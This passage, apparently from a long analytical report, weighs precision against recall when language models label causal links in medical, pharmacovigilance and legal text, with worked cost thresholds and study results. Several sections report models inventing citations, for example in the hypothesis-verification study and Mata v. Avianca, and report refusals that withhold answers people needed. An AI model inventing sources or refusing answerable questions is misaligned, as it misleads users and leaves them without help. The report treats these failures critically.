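A third option is to leave a pair undecided. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described the best rule for a recognition system that may decline to answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two classes. If every mistake costs 1 and declining costs c, the system should answer "yes" when p is above 1 − c, answer "no" when p is below c, and decline otherwise. With c = 0.2, it declines when p is between 20% and 80%.

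When the two mistakes have different costs, the band is no longer centred on 50%. Let d be the cost of passing a pair to a reviewer who always gets it right. The model should then:

- assert the link if p > 1 − d / a
- leave it out if p < d / b
- pass it to the reviewer otherwise

Suppose a false link carries a loss of a = 9, a missed link b = 1 and a review d = 0.5. Pairs with more than a 94% probability of being causal go into the network, pairs below 50% stay out, and a reviewer checks those in between. Without a reviewer, the threshold would be 90%, which would leave out most of the pairs in between. Review therefore mainly recovers links that this threshold would miss. It is worth using only if d is less than ab / (a + b), here 0.9, because above that value no pair is worth reviewing.

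If the costs are unknown, a user can limit the reviewer's workload instead. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) sets two thresholds by capping the share of each class that the system may leave undecided.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for a model to decline to answer. In ambiguity rejection, the information does not settle the answer, as when a report mentions two events but leaves their relation unclear. In novelty rejection, the case is too different from the examples the model learned from. A probability threshold works much better for ambiguity than for novelty, because a model can assign a high probability to a wrong answer when the material is unfamiliar.

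### Errors along a chain

People often use causal networks to follow a chain of events, and a chain fails if any of its links is false. If each link has precision P and the errors are independent, the chance that all k links are correct is P^k. At 90% precision, a three-link chain is correct 73% of the time, and a seven-link chain is correct less than half the time. For a three-link chain to be correct 90% of the time, each link needs a precision of 96.5%.

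Compounding is a strong argument for precision, but recall compounds in the same way. A model recovers a true chain only if it finds every link. Under the same assumption of independence, the two prompts would give:

| Links in the chain | Plain prompt, precision / recall | "One-step" prompt, precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% / 74% | 53% / 44% |
| 2 | 11% / 55% | 29% / 20% |
| 3 | 4% / 41% | 15% / 9% |

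The cautious prompt produces far fewer false chains, but it finds only about one in eleven true three-link chains. Neither result would be of much use to someone tracing the causes of an accident.

Errors in real documents are unlikely to be independent. Neighbouring links share an event, and a model that misreads one passage may get both wrong. When errors cluster, more chains are fully correct than the formula predicts. For three links at 90% precision, the true figure must lie between 70%, if no two errors fall in the same chain, and 90%, if all three links are always wrong together. The estimate of 73%, which assumes independence, could therefore be up to 3 percentage points too high or 17 too low. At 53% precision the range runs from 0% to 53%, so the estimate of 15% is very uncertain.

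These limits assume that the links in chains are as precise as links in general. Links in chains may be less precise, because an event with many false links appears in many chains. A chain of true links can also support a false conclusion. For example, a falling boulder makes a hiker duck, and ducking saves the hiker's life, but the boulder does not cause the hiker to survive. Zhao and colleagues recommend in their survey that future tests include long causal chains, which would let researchers measure these effects directly.

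### When recall matters more

The same cost rule favours recall when false links do little harm. In screening, a reviewer examines every link the model asserts, and a false link wastes only the time it takes to reject it. If each review has a cost of k and the reviewer makes no mistakes, the model should assert a link whenever p is above k / b. If k is a twentieth of b, the cost of a missed link, the threshold is 5%.

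Partial review also lowers the threshold. Suppose an uncorrected false link does nine times as much harm as a miss, but readers catch 90% of false links before anyone acts on them. Ignoring the time checking takes, the average false link then does 0.9 times as much harm as a miss, and the threshold falls from 90% to 47%. If readers catch only half of the false links, the threshold is 82%. The case for recall therefore depends on how often people actually check.

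Roberts, Bedrick and colleagues (2026) make the most direct argument for recall in *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor*. They write about clinical tools that search and summarise patient records, but their reasoning applies more widely. A reader can check a false claim by following a link to its source, whereas finding every omission requires reading the whole record, which defeats the purpose of the tool. All eight clinicians interviewed so far in an ongoing study raised concerns about invented information, but none had thought seriously about omissions until the interviewer asked.

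The example with 1,000 pairs shows the same asymmetry. After the plain prompt, a reviewer reads 398 asserted links to find 132 true ones, or about three per true link. After the "one-step" prompt, a reviewer looking for the 98 missed links searches the 853 pairs the model left out, or nearly nine per missed link. Precision is also easier to estimate than recall, because an evaluator can estimate it by reading the asserted links, while estimating recall requires searching through everything else.

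Roberts and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in their argument. Users seldom verify sources, so many false claims also go unnoticed, and no large study has measured the harm from omissions. Causal links raise a further problem because checking them takes more judgment than checking a fact. A reader can quickly confirm from a source passage that a patient took a drug, but the passage may mention the drug and a rash without showing whether the drug caused the rash. False causal links are therefore harder to remove than Roberts and colleagues assume.

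Roberts and colleagues also expect omissions to outlast invented claims, because search methods are improving more slowly than language models. This prediction applies to causal labelling only when a document collection is so large that a model must search it rather than read it in full.

### A broad first pass and a strict check

Instead of choosing one threshold for the whole task, a user can run a broad first pass to find candidates and a second step to reject the false ones. The first pass raises the share of causal pairs from 18% of the original 1,000 to 33% of the 398 that the plain prompt passes on. The table compares two assumed checkers for the second step, with their recall and specificity in brackets.

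| Procedure | Pairs checked | True links | Misses | False links | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "One-step" prompt alone | 0 | 79 | 98 | 68 | 53% |
| Checker alone (90%, 90%) | 1,000 | 159 | 18 | 82 | 66% |
| Plain prompt, then checker (90%, 90%) | 398 | 119 | 58 | 27 | 82% |
| Plain prompt, then strict checker (80%, 97%) | 398 | 105 | 72 | 8 | 93% |

With the first checker, the two-step procedure outputs about as many links as the "one-step" prompt alone, but 119 of them are correct, compared with 79 for the prompt. If a false link is as bad as a missed one, the procedure is better overall than the prompt as long as having to do each check is less than about a fifth as bad as a miss.

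If a false link is nine times as bad as a missed one, a checker needs 90% precision, which the strict checker reaches but the first, at 82%, does not. The strict checker's errors do as much harm as 143 misses, compared with 177 for asserting no links, so it is still worth using if the burden of each of its 398 checks is at most about 8% of the harm of a miss. It also finds more true links than the "one-step" prompt. Strict checking after a broad pass can therefore justify using a labeller where a cautious prompt alone cannot.

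The order of the steps also affects how many resources they use. Hendrickx and colleagues note that a filter placed first reduces the number of cases that a resource-intensive predictor has to handle. But the second step cannot recover a link that the first one missed, so with the plain prompt as the first step, recall cannot exceed 74%, however good the checker is. High-recall models suit the first step much better. In *Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models* (2026), most models accepted every true hypothesis, though they also accepted at least half of the false ones.

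These calculations assume that the checker's errors are unrelated to those of the first pass. But the false links that reach the checker already looked causal to a model, so they are probably harder to reject than ordinary non-causal pairs. A second prompt to the same model may repeat the mistake, and a hurried reviewer may accept a persuasive explanation. If the first checker rejected only half of the false links instead of 90%, precision would be 47%, lower than with the "one-step" prompt alone. A user should therefore measure the checker's accuracy on links the first pass accepted, since its accuracy on randomly chosen pairs could be much higher.

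## Evidence from medical and legal text

Prompted models report too many causal links when they assess medical hypotheses or identify causal statements in research abstracts. With suspected drug reactions, they both report false reactions and miss real ones, and a missed reaction can do more harm than a false alarm. In law, the right balance between precision and recall depends on whether someone is searching a case file for evidence or drafting a claim.

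### Medical hypotheses

*Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models*, by Ahmed and colleagues, tested eight models on 17 hypotheses from an earlier study of diabetic patients who kept returning to the emergency room. A typical hypothesis is that poor circulation in the leg veins causes foot ulcers. Four clinicians had checked the hypotheses and supported 11 of them. Ahmed and colleagues asked each model whether published research supported each hypothesis, and told it to cite three papers for every "yes".

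Seven of the models accepted all 11 true hypotheses, for a recall of 100%. The table shows how many false ones they rejected, calculated from their total correct answers.

| Model | False hypotheses rejected (of 6) | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program that always answers "yes" | 0 | 0% | 65% |
| Mistral, Qwen, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini Flash, Gemini Pro | 1 each | 17% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2 | 33% | 73% |
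| Llama-4-Maverick | 3 | 50% | 79% |

Five of the models therefore did better than the always-"yes" program on only one hypothesis. (The table leaves out GPT-4o because its published scores fit a set of 13 true and 4 false hypotheses, not 11 and 6.) Precision looks respectable only because most of the hypotheses were true. If one hypothesis in ten were true, a model with 100% recall and 17% specificity would have a precision of 12%.

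With only six false hypotheses, a single answer changes specificity by 17 percentage points. For a model that rejected one of the six, the true specificity could be anywhere from below 1% to 64%. Testing more models on the same six hypotheses does little to narrow that range.

The prompt may also have encouraged "yes" answers, because it told the model to imagine being a medical researcher "trying to provide evidence" for the hypothesis. It then asked whether such evidence existed, whereas the clinicians had judged whether the hypothesis was valid. If a model found a real paper supporting a hypothesis that the clinicians had rejected, its "yes" would count as a false positive.

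However, real papers cannot explain every "yes", because only 103 of the 369 papers that the eight models supplied existed. Gemini Pro supplied 48 papers, of which 28 existed and 21 supported the hypothesis. Mistral supplied 46, none of which existed, yet it accepted all 11 true hypotheses. A reader who checked the sources would therefore find the invented papers, but could not use them to tell the true hypotheses from the false ones.

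### Causal statements in abstracts and patient reviews

Kunle-John, Paul and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *PubMedCausal*. They labelled 30,000 passages of up to five sentences from medical abstracts. Only 13% of the passages state a cause and its effect, even though all the abstracts came from a search for the word "causality". They compared prompted language models with PubMedBERT, a small model fine-tuned on half of the passages. The table shows results for the other 15,000. Its counts are calculated from precision and recall, except for PubMedBERT's.

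| Model | Precision | Recall | Passages wrongly called causal | Causal passages missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedBERT, fine-tuned | 73% | 75% | 550 | 494 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 30% | 64% | 2,930 | 710 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 23% | 87% | 5,860 | 260 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21% | 50% | 3,680 | 980 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 16% | 88% | 9,170 | 230 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 46% | 32% | 720 | 1,340 |

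Every prompted model had higher recall than precision, and DeepSeek-7B labeled 70% of the non-causal passages as causal. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B removed four fifths of its false positives, but the fine-tuned model missed two thirds of the causal passages. It also became better at distinguishing causal from non-causal passages, as its d′ rose from about 0.6 to 1.1. The same training reduced DeepSeek-7B's precision to 13.5%, about what random guessing would give.

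The labels are hard to reproduce. Pairs of annotators agreed on 90% of passages, with a kappa of 0.48, before a panel settled their disputes. If both annotators marked the same share of passages as causal, one scored against the other would have an F1 of about 54%. Llama-3.3-70B, the best prompted model, had an F1 of 41%, closer to that of a single annotator than to the 74% of PubMedBERT, which was trained on 15,000 of the final labels. But Llama-3.3-70B made four times as many false positives as misses, while an annotator's errors would be split about evenly between the two.

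Some of those false positives are hedged claims that would still interest a doctor, or anyone looking for early signs of a drug's side effects. Under the annotation rules, "untreated hypertension can increase stroke risk" is causal but "hypertension may increase stroke risk" is not, and annotators should leave doubtful cases unmarked. The prompts also excluded hedged claims, so a model that marked the second sentence as causal was not following its instructions.

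PubMedBERT produced similar numbers of false positives and false negatives, but it was more likely to miss passages in which every cause was implied. It found only 50% of these, compared with 84% of passages with at least one explicitly worded cause. The annotators' examples of implied causes include a statement that sexual victimisation "significantly increased the likelihood" of a diagnosis of psychosis. A labeller with good overall precision and recall can therefore still miss many statements about risk factors.

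Kunle-John and colleagues also had models copy out the phrases for each cause and effect. The best model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, reached an F1 of 68% under loose matching, and its most common error was getting only one of the two phrases right. As in the extraction test by Anuyah and colleagues, every passage contained a causal link, so the result does not measure how often the model would invent one.

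Patients' own accounts bring a different problem, because people take drugs for conditions they already have. Zavarella, Bertolini and colleagues (*LLM-Powered Knowledge Graph of Causal Relations in Drug Reviews*, 2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter medical model on hospital discharge notes and ran it on about 19,200 online drug reviews. Three annotators then checked 40 links of each type. Precision was 70% for "cause" and 78% for "prevent". Overall precision was 73%, but the average was 67% without the non-causal class, where precision was 97%.

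The model seems to have sometimes taken the reason for using a drug as its effect. Accutane treats acne and Mirena is a contraceptive, but the model drew the link "Accutane causes acne" from 33 reviews and "Mirena causes birth control" from 60. Some of the Accutane reviewers may have described a flare-up at the start of treatment, but that would not explain the Mirena link. Zavarella and colleagues did not measure how many real links in the reviews the model missed.

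### How experts assess a suspected drug reaction

Regulators collect reports from patients and health workers who suspect that a medicine caused harm. The US system received more than two million reports in 2025, up from about 780,000 in 2011 (Heckmann, Vermillet and colleagues, 2026, *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance*). For each report, an assessor judges how likely it is that the drug caused the event in that patient.

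Many assessors use the Naranjo scale, which dates from 1981. It has ten questions, and an unknown answer scores 0.

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Are there earlier conclusive reports of this reaction? | +1 | 0 |
| 2. Did the event come after the drug? | +2 | −1 |
| 3. Did the patient improve when the drug stopped? | +1 | 0 |
| 4. Did the event return when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 |
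| 5. Could something else have caused the event? | −1 | +2 |
| 6. Did the event return with a placebo? | −1 | +1 |
| 7. Did tests find a toxic level of the drug? | +1 | 0 |
| 8. Did severity change with the dose? | +1 | 0 |
| 9. Has the patient reacted to a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 |
| 10. Does objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 |

A total of 9 or more means that the drug is a "definite" cause, 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful". The other common scale, from the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre (WHO-UMC), doesn't use points. The assessor weighs the whole case and chooses "certain", "probable", "possible" or "unlikely", or one of two categories for reports with too little information.

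Experts do not agree on the best method. *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods* cites a 2008 review that found 34 methods. *Comparison of agreement and rational uses of the WHO and Naranjo* notes that there is no gold standard and that nobody had validated either scale. A test on these scales therefore measures how closely a model matches expert judgment, which may be wrong about what harmed the patient.

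### Models on the Naranjo scale

In April 2026, Heckmann, Vermillet and their team gave GPT-5.2 723 of the US reports and compared its answers with scores that four assessors had agreed on. The model's final category matched the assessors' for only 45% of reports. GPT-5.2 output "probable" more often, while the assessors mostly chose "possible".

Two questions account for most of the difference between GPT-5.2 and the assessors. The assessors gave no points for timing in 99% of cases, because the reports lacked treatment dates. GPT-5.2 often inferred the timing from context and gave two points, which is enough to raise a report from 3 points ("possible") to 5 ("probable"). On objective evidence, GPT-5.2 was stricter and withheld a point in 247 reports where the assessors had given one.

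If every disagreement about timing added two points, GPT-5.2's average score would rise by 0.73. The stricter answers on evidence would lower it by 0.34. The net effect would be 0.39 points, close to the actual gap between GPT-5.2's average of 2.88 and the assessors' 2.51. A small gap in the averages can therefore hide large errors in opposite directions. The correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.08, so raising the threshold for "probable" would not make the model agree with the experts. (The experts' scores also varied little, which lowers any correlation.)

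Heckmann and colleagues report that agreement rose from 45% to 72% when they chose the model's temperature, a setting that controls randomness, separately for each case. That gain would be hard to obtain in practice because the score used to choose the temperature includes agreement with the experts' answers, which would not exist for a new report. Temperature had no consistent effect across cases, so the method may simply have picked the best of several attempts.

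Earlier studies used older or smaller models. *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models for Causality Assessment of Individual Case Safety Reports* (Abate, Poncato and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT and Gemini on reports of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination. Later papers give ChatGPT's agreement with experts in that study as either 34% or 71%, so the study is a poor baseline for measuring progress.

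Heckmann, Papoutsi and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering for Causality Assessment*, tested small medical models on 150 reports. With the same reports and prompting style, the best model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, agreed with the experts on 63.3% of final categories with the Naranjo scale but only 23.3% with the WHO scale. When information was missing, the experts often answered "unknown", but the models tended to give a definite answer.

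Even the 63.3% may reflect little medical reasoning. According to the paper, 96 reports were rated "possible", almost exactly the number on which the model and the experts agreed. If these are the same reports, a program that always answered "possible" would have done as well.

The highest agreement comes from a system that leaves the scoring to a junior assessor. In *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (Lopez, Boccia and Sessa, 2026), four language-model agents searched the literature, checked the drug's label, classified the event as a sign or a symptom, and wrote an assessment. The assessor read this material and assigned the Naranjo points. The final categories matched the reference for 79.4% of 1,562 drug-event pairs, with a kappa of 0.59.

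A junior assessor also scored the same reports for the reference before a senior expert reviewed them. If the same person produced both sets of scores, some of the agreement measures that person's consistency. High percentage agreement can also be misleading when most pairs have the same answer. Agreement on whether something else could have caused the event was 85.4%, but kappa was only 0.27. Checking for alternative causes is the main defence against a spurious link, so this low kappa matters more than the overall figure.

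### Models on the WHO-UMC scale

Models did considerably better when the reports were complete. *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used 55 US cases with start and end dates for every drug, containing 337 drug–event pairs. After practice rounds to align their use of the scale, three experts rated each pair independently, and the majority rating was final.

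Ha and colleagues tried six prompting methods on two GPT-5.4 models and two Gemini 2.5 models. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, matching the experts on 80% of pairs, while the full GPT-5.4 reached 69% with its best prompt. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Flash's results over five runs.

| Experts' category | Pairs | Share that the model put in the same category |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 5 | 92% |
| Probable | 87 | 79% |
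| Possible | 39 | 28% |
| Unlikely | 205 | 91% |

These results can be compared with the yes-or-no tests by counting "certain" and "probable" as asserting a causal link. The published figures then imply a precision of 79–82% and a recall of 80–82%, so the model had almost no bias towards either answer. If "possible" also counts, precision is 85% and recall is 83%. These figures are far better than those for prompted models on news reports or abstracts, but Ha and colleagues chose the best of 24 combinations of model and prompt using the same cases they report.

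The errors were concentrated among the doubtful pairs. Of those that the experts called "possible", the model labeled 41% "unlikely" and 32% "probable". Ha and colleagues suggest that experts should review the pairs that a model labels "possible". In an average run, the experts would read about 35 pairs and catch only 24 of the model's 66 errors. The other 42 are among pairs to which the model gave seemingly more definite labels.

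Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than GPT-5.2, but the difference cannot be attributed to the model alone, because the scales and the reports also differed. Having the dates probably helped Gemini a great deal, since GPT-5.2's clearest error was to infer timing that the report did not give.

### Which models answer "uncertain"

A cautious labeller has to recognise when the available information is not enough to decide a case. *PSEBench* (Han, Young and colleagues, 2026) tests this for a related decision. Minnesota requires hospitals to report 29 kinds of serious event, and safety staff decide which incidents qualify. The test concerns reporting rules, not causes, but it offers "uncertain" as a third answer and includes cases where that answer is correct.

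Han and colleagues used a language model to write 5,074 incident descriptions from templates that determined the correct answer. In 257 of them, the facts are complete, but the rules either don't cover the case or contradict each other. The last column of the table is calculated from each model's published F1 for detecting uncertain cases.

| Model | Ambiguous cases called "uncertain" | Ambiguous cases called "reportable" | "Uncertain" answers that were right |
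|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66.5% | 32.3% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.4% | 23.7% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56.8% | 40.1% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.3% | 52.1% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37.7% | 54.9% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.2% | 65.0% | 6% |
| GPT-5 | 7.8% | 72.4% | 36% |
| MedGemma (27B) | 0% | 98.4% | none given on these cases |

When models did not answer "uncertain", most chose "reportable", the equivalent of a false alarm. GPT-5.5 handled ambiguous cases far better than GPT-5, although their accuracy on complete reports was similar, at 98% and 97%. High accuracy on clear cases therefore does not reliably predict how a model handles ambiguous ones. Medical training did not help, since the three medical models called at most 2.3% of the ambiguous cases "uncertain".

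Llama-3.1-8B labeled about 1,170 cases "uncertain", but only 75 of them were ambiguous, so frequent use of that label is not evidence of good judgment. A reviewer who received these cases would mostly be reading incidents with a clear answer.

The 257 ambiguous cases come from 11 templates, so a model that misread a few of the rules could get many cases wrong. The ambiguity seems real, since two patient-safety experts checked 30 of these cases and agreed that all were ambiguous.

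In other cases, the model lacked a fact that it could get by asking. GPT-5.5 asked no question in 16% of these cases, and MedGemma asked none in 99.7%. An assistant for drug reactions could also ask for a missing treatment date instead of inferring it. GPT-5.2 could not ask questions in the Naranjo test.

### The clinical case for recall

If an assessor wrongly blames a drug, a patient may give up a useful medicine and a regulator may follow a false lead. If the assessor misses a real reaction, the patient may take the drug again, and many other people may take it too. Ha and colleagues point out that safety monitoring exists partly to find reactions that trials did not fully reveal. At the first stage of monitoring, a false alarm mostly wastes an expert's time, so under the cost rule the threshold for keeping a report should be low, and the threshold for a final decision to withdraw the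 drug should be higher.

None of the drug studies above measured harm to patients from either error, so this argument is about likely consequences. Ha and colleagues' figures illustrate what a first stage might look like. If assessors set aside every pair that Gemini 2.5 Flash called "unlikely", they would have 129 of the 337 pairs left to read, but they would lose about 7 of the 92 pairs that experts called "probable" or "certain" and 16 of the 39 "possible" ones. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how serious the lost reactions are, which cannot be determined from an average.

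Omissions can also occur before a model evaluates any text. A patient's record may be too long to read in full, so many clinical tools first search it and give the model only the notes that seem relevant. Roberts and colleagues expect retrieval to limit clinical tools more than hallucination does. They distinguish between a search that fails to return an important note and a model that receives the note but leaves it out of its answer. They also count using an outdated test result as an omission, because the newer result is missing.

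In causal assessment, an omission of this kind can create a false positive. Suppose a patient with liver damage had hepatitis, but the search misses the note that records it. An assessor who saw the note would answer that something else could have caused the damage, which scores −1 on the Naranjo scale. Without the note, the assessor may answer "no", which scores +2. The three-point difference could raise the drug from "possible" to "probable". A stricter threshold is a poor remedy here because the case looks stronger without the evidence against it. An omission can also hide a true link, for example if the search misses an earlier reaction to the same drug.

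Roberts and colleagues describe one way to measure omissions, in which an expert lists the facts that a complete answer should contain and an assessor checks which of them appear. For causal questions, such a list would have to include alternative causes as well as evidence for the suspected one. Roberts and colleagues consider it infeasible for every hospital to fully evaluate each new tool, so they suggest combining human and automated checks.

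### What counts as a cause in civil law

Someone who sues over an injury usually has to prove that the defendant's conduct caused it. Courts generally start by asking whether the harm would have happened without the conduct, which is called the but-for test. In the English case *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital*, a doctor negligently failed to examine a man who had drunk tea containing arsenic, and the man died. The claim failed because he would probably have died even with proper care.

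The but-for test gives the wrong answer when two causes are each sufficient. If two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, neither passes the test, and courts use other tests to avoid excusing both. The but-for test also counts too many things as causes, including the defendant's birth. Courts therefore also ask whether the conduct is closely enough connected to the harm to justify liability. The preconditions that make up most of MAVEN-ERE's causal links resemble but-for causes, so a model trained on those labels would mark many events as causes that no court would treat as grounds for liability.

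In a civil case, the claimant must normally show that causation is more likely than not. This threshold, just above 50%, treats a wrongful finding against a defendant as about as bad as a wrongful rejection of a claim, so it is not a reason for conservative labelling. But the standard applies to a court that has heard evidence from both sides. A model given one letter from a case file has much less evidence, and a probability of 51% based on that letter does not mean that the claimant has met the standard.

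Cases about drugs and chemicals often separate general from specific causation. General causation is whether a substance can cause a disease at all, and specific causation is whether it caused this claimant's disease. Population studies can support the first without settling the second. Suppose that 100 people in an unexposed group develop the disease, compared with 150 in an exposed group of the same size. The relative risk is 1.5. About 100 of the exposed cases would have happened anyway, so the chance that exposure caused a given one is 50 in 150:

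probability of specific causation = (relative risk − 1) / relative risk

The result is 33%, which is too low for a claimant with no other evidence to prove causation, even though the substance does cause the disease. At a relative risk of 2, the probability is exactly 50%. The formula assumes that the study is unbiased, that the claimant resembles the people in it, and that exposure adds new cases rather than bringing forward cases that would have occurred later. Courts differ on whether to require a doubling of risk, and evidence about the individual claimant can change the figure.

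The Naranjo scale also combines general and specific causation. Its first question concerns the general link, and most of the others concern the individual patient. If a language model fills in the specific link based on the general one, it adds the element that the claimant has to prove.

### Weighting legal errors by severity

Case files also mix allegations, testimony, expert opinion and findings. In a complaint, the statement that a solvent caused an illness is an allegation, while the same words in a judgment may be a finding of fact. The *PubMedCausal* rules would exclude many reported claims, but a lawyer would want to keep them, along with the speaker's name. A useful test of causal labelling in law would record who asserts each link, whether it concerns general or specific causation, and whether a court accepted it. Error rates for invented legal citations don't measure causal labelling,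 because a brief whose citations are all real can still identify the wrong cause.

Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, propose a way to score legal answers that could include causal claims, although they do not discuss causation. They ask whether a legal authority supports each claim that could change what a user does. The authority must exist, be current, apply to the facts and support the whole claim. In their main example, a user has lost a case against a US federal agency and asks how long they have to appeal. A model could cite a real rule that gives 30 days, but another part of the same rule gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party.

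The labels include "partial support", for a source that supports only a narrower claim than the one made. This label would fit a study of general causation if a model cited it as proof that a chemical caused one claimant's illness.

Taranukhin and Shwartz would then weight each unsupported claim by the harm it could do. Background statements are low-risk, claims that affect planning are medium-risk, and claims about matters such as deadlines, eligibility or detention are high-risk. Reviewers with legal training would help set the weights in advance and report how much the results depend on them.

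The choice of weights can decide which model looks safer. Suppose one model makes ten unsupported low-risk claims and another makes two unsupported high-risk ones. If a high-risk claim counts ten times as much as a low-risk one, the second model looks worse, with a weighted total of 20 against 10. At four times as much, its total falls to 8 and it looks better. No study of actual harm yet supports either weight, and Taranukhin and Shwartz leave such a study to future work.

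A score that counts only unsupported claims would reward a model for refusing to answer. Taranukhin and Shwartz therefore also score whether the model answered, narrowed its claim, asked for missing facts, gave a warning, corrected a false assumption or declined. On this part, a model gets no credit if it presents an unsupported high-risk claim as settled law, and only limited credit if it refuses entirely when it could have given a narrower answer. Taranukhin and Shwartz cite a 2022 finding that low-income Americans received too little legal help, or none, for 92% of their civil legal problems, so a refusal may leave someone with no guidance.

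Their evidence so far shows only that reviewers can apply the labels. They wrote 18 sample answers to six questions by hand and scored 42 claim-authority pairs, but did not test a model. For causal labelling, the scheme would also need a weight for each missed link, because missing a real cause can lose a case, just as asserting a false one can.

### Drafting an allegation and reviewing documents

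Precision matters most when a lawyer presents a causal claim to a court. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a complaint certifies that its factual claims, including any claim that a product caused an injury, have evidentiary support. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a court used the same rule to sanction lawyers who had cited cases invented by ChatGPT.

The rule also lets a lawyer allege something that will likely have support after further investigation, if the complaint specifically identifies it as such. A model that helps with drafting could use a similar category for causal links with some evidence, instead of asserting them or leaving them out.

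In document review, which comes earlier, lawyers search large collections of emails, memos and reports for anything relevant to the case. A reviewer can reject a false hit in a few minutes, but a missed memo may be the only evidence that an engineer had traced an accident to a faulty valve.

Suppose that 500 of 100,000 documents bear on the cause of an accident, and compare two made-up models:

| Model | Recall | Precision | Documents to read | Relevant documents found | Relevant documents missed |
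|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 90% | 5% | 9,000 | 450 | 50 |
| Cautious | 40% | 90% | 222 | 200 | 300 |

The broad model's precision would be too low for a legal complaint, but it reduces the reviewers' reading by 91%. Compared with the cautious model, it gives them about 35 extra documents to read for each additional relevant one. The extra reading is worthwhile if missing a relevant document is worse than reading 35 irrelevant ones, as it often would be in a serious injury case.

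Lawyers may use the same causal link twice in a case, first to choose which documents to read and later to decide what to allege in court. A 10% chance that a memo identifies the cause may be enough reason to read the memo, but not to allege that cause. A model can serve both purposes if it gives a reliable probability and points to the relevant passage, but not if it only labels the memo "causal" or "not causal".
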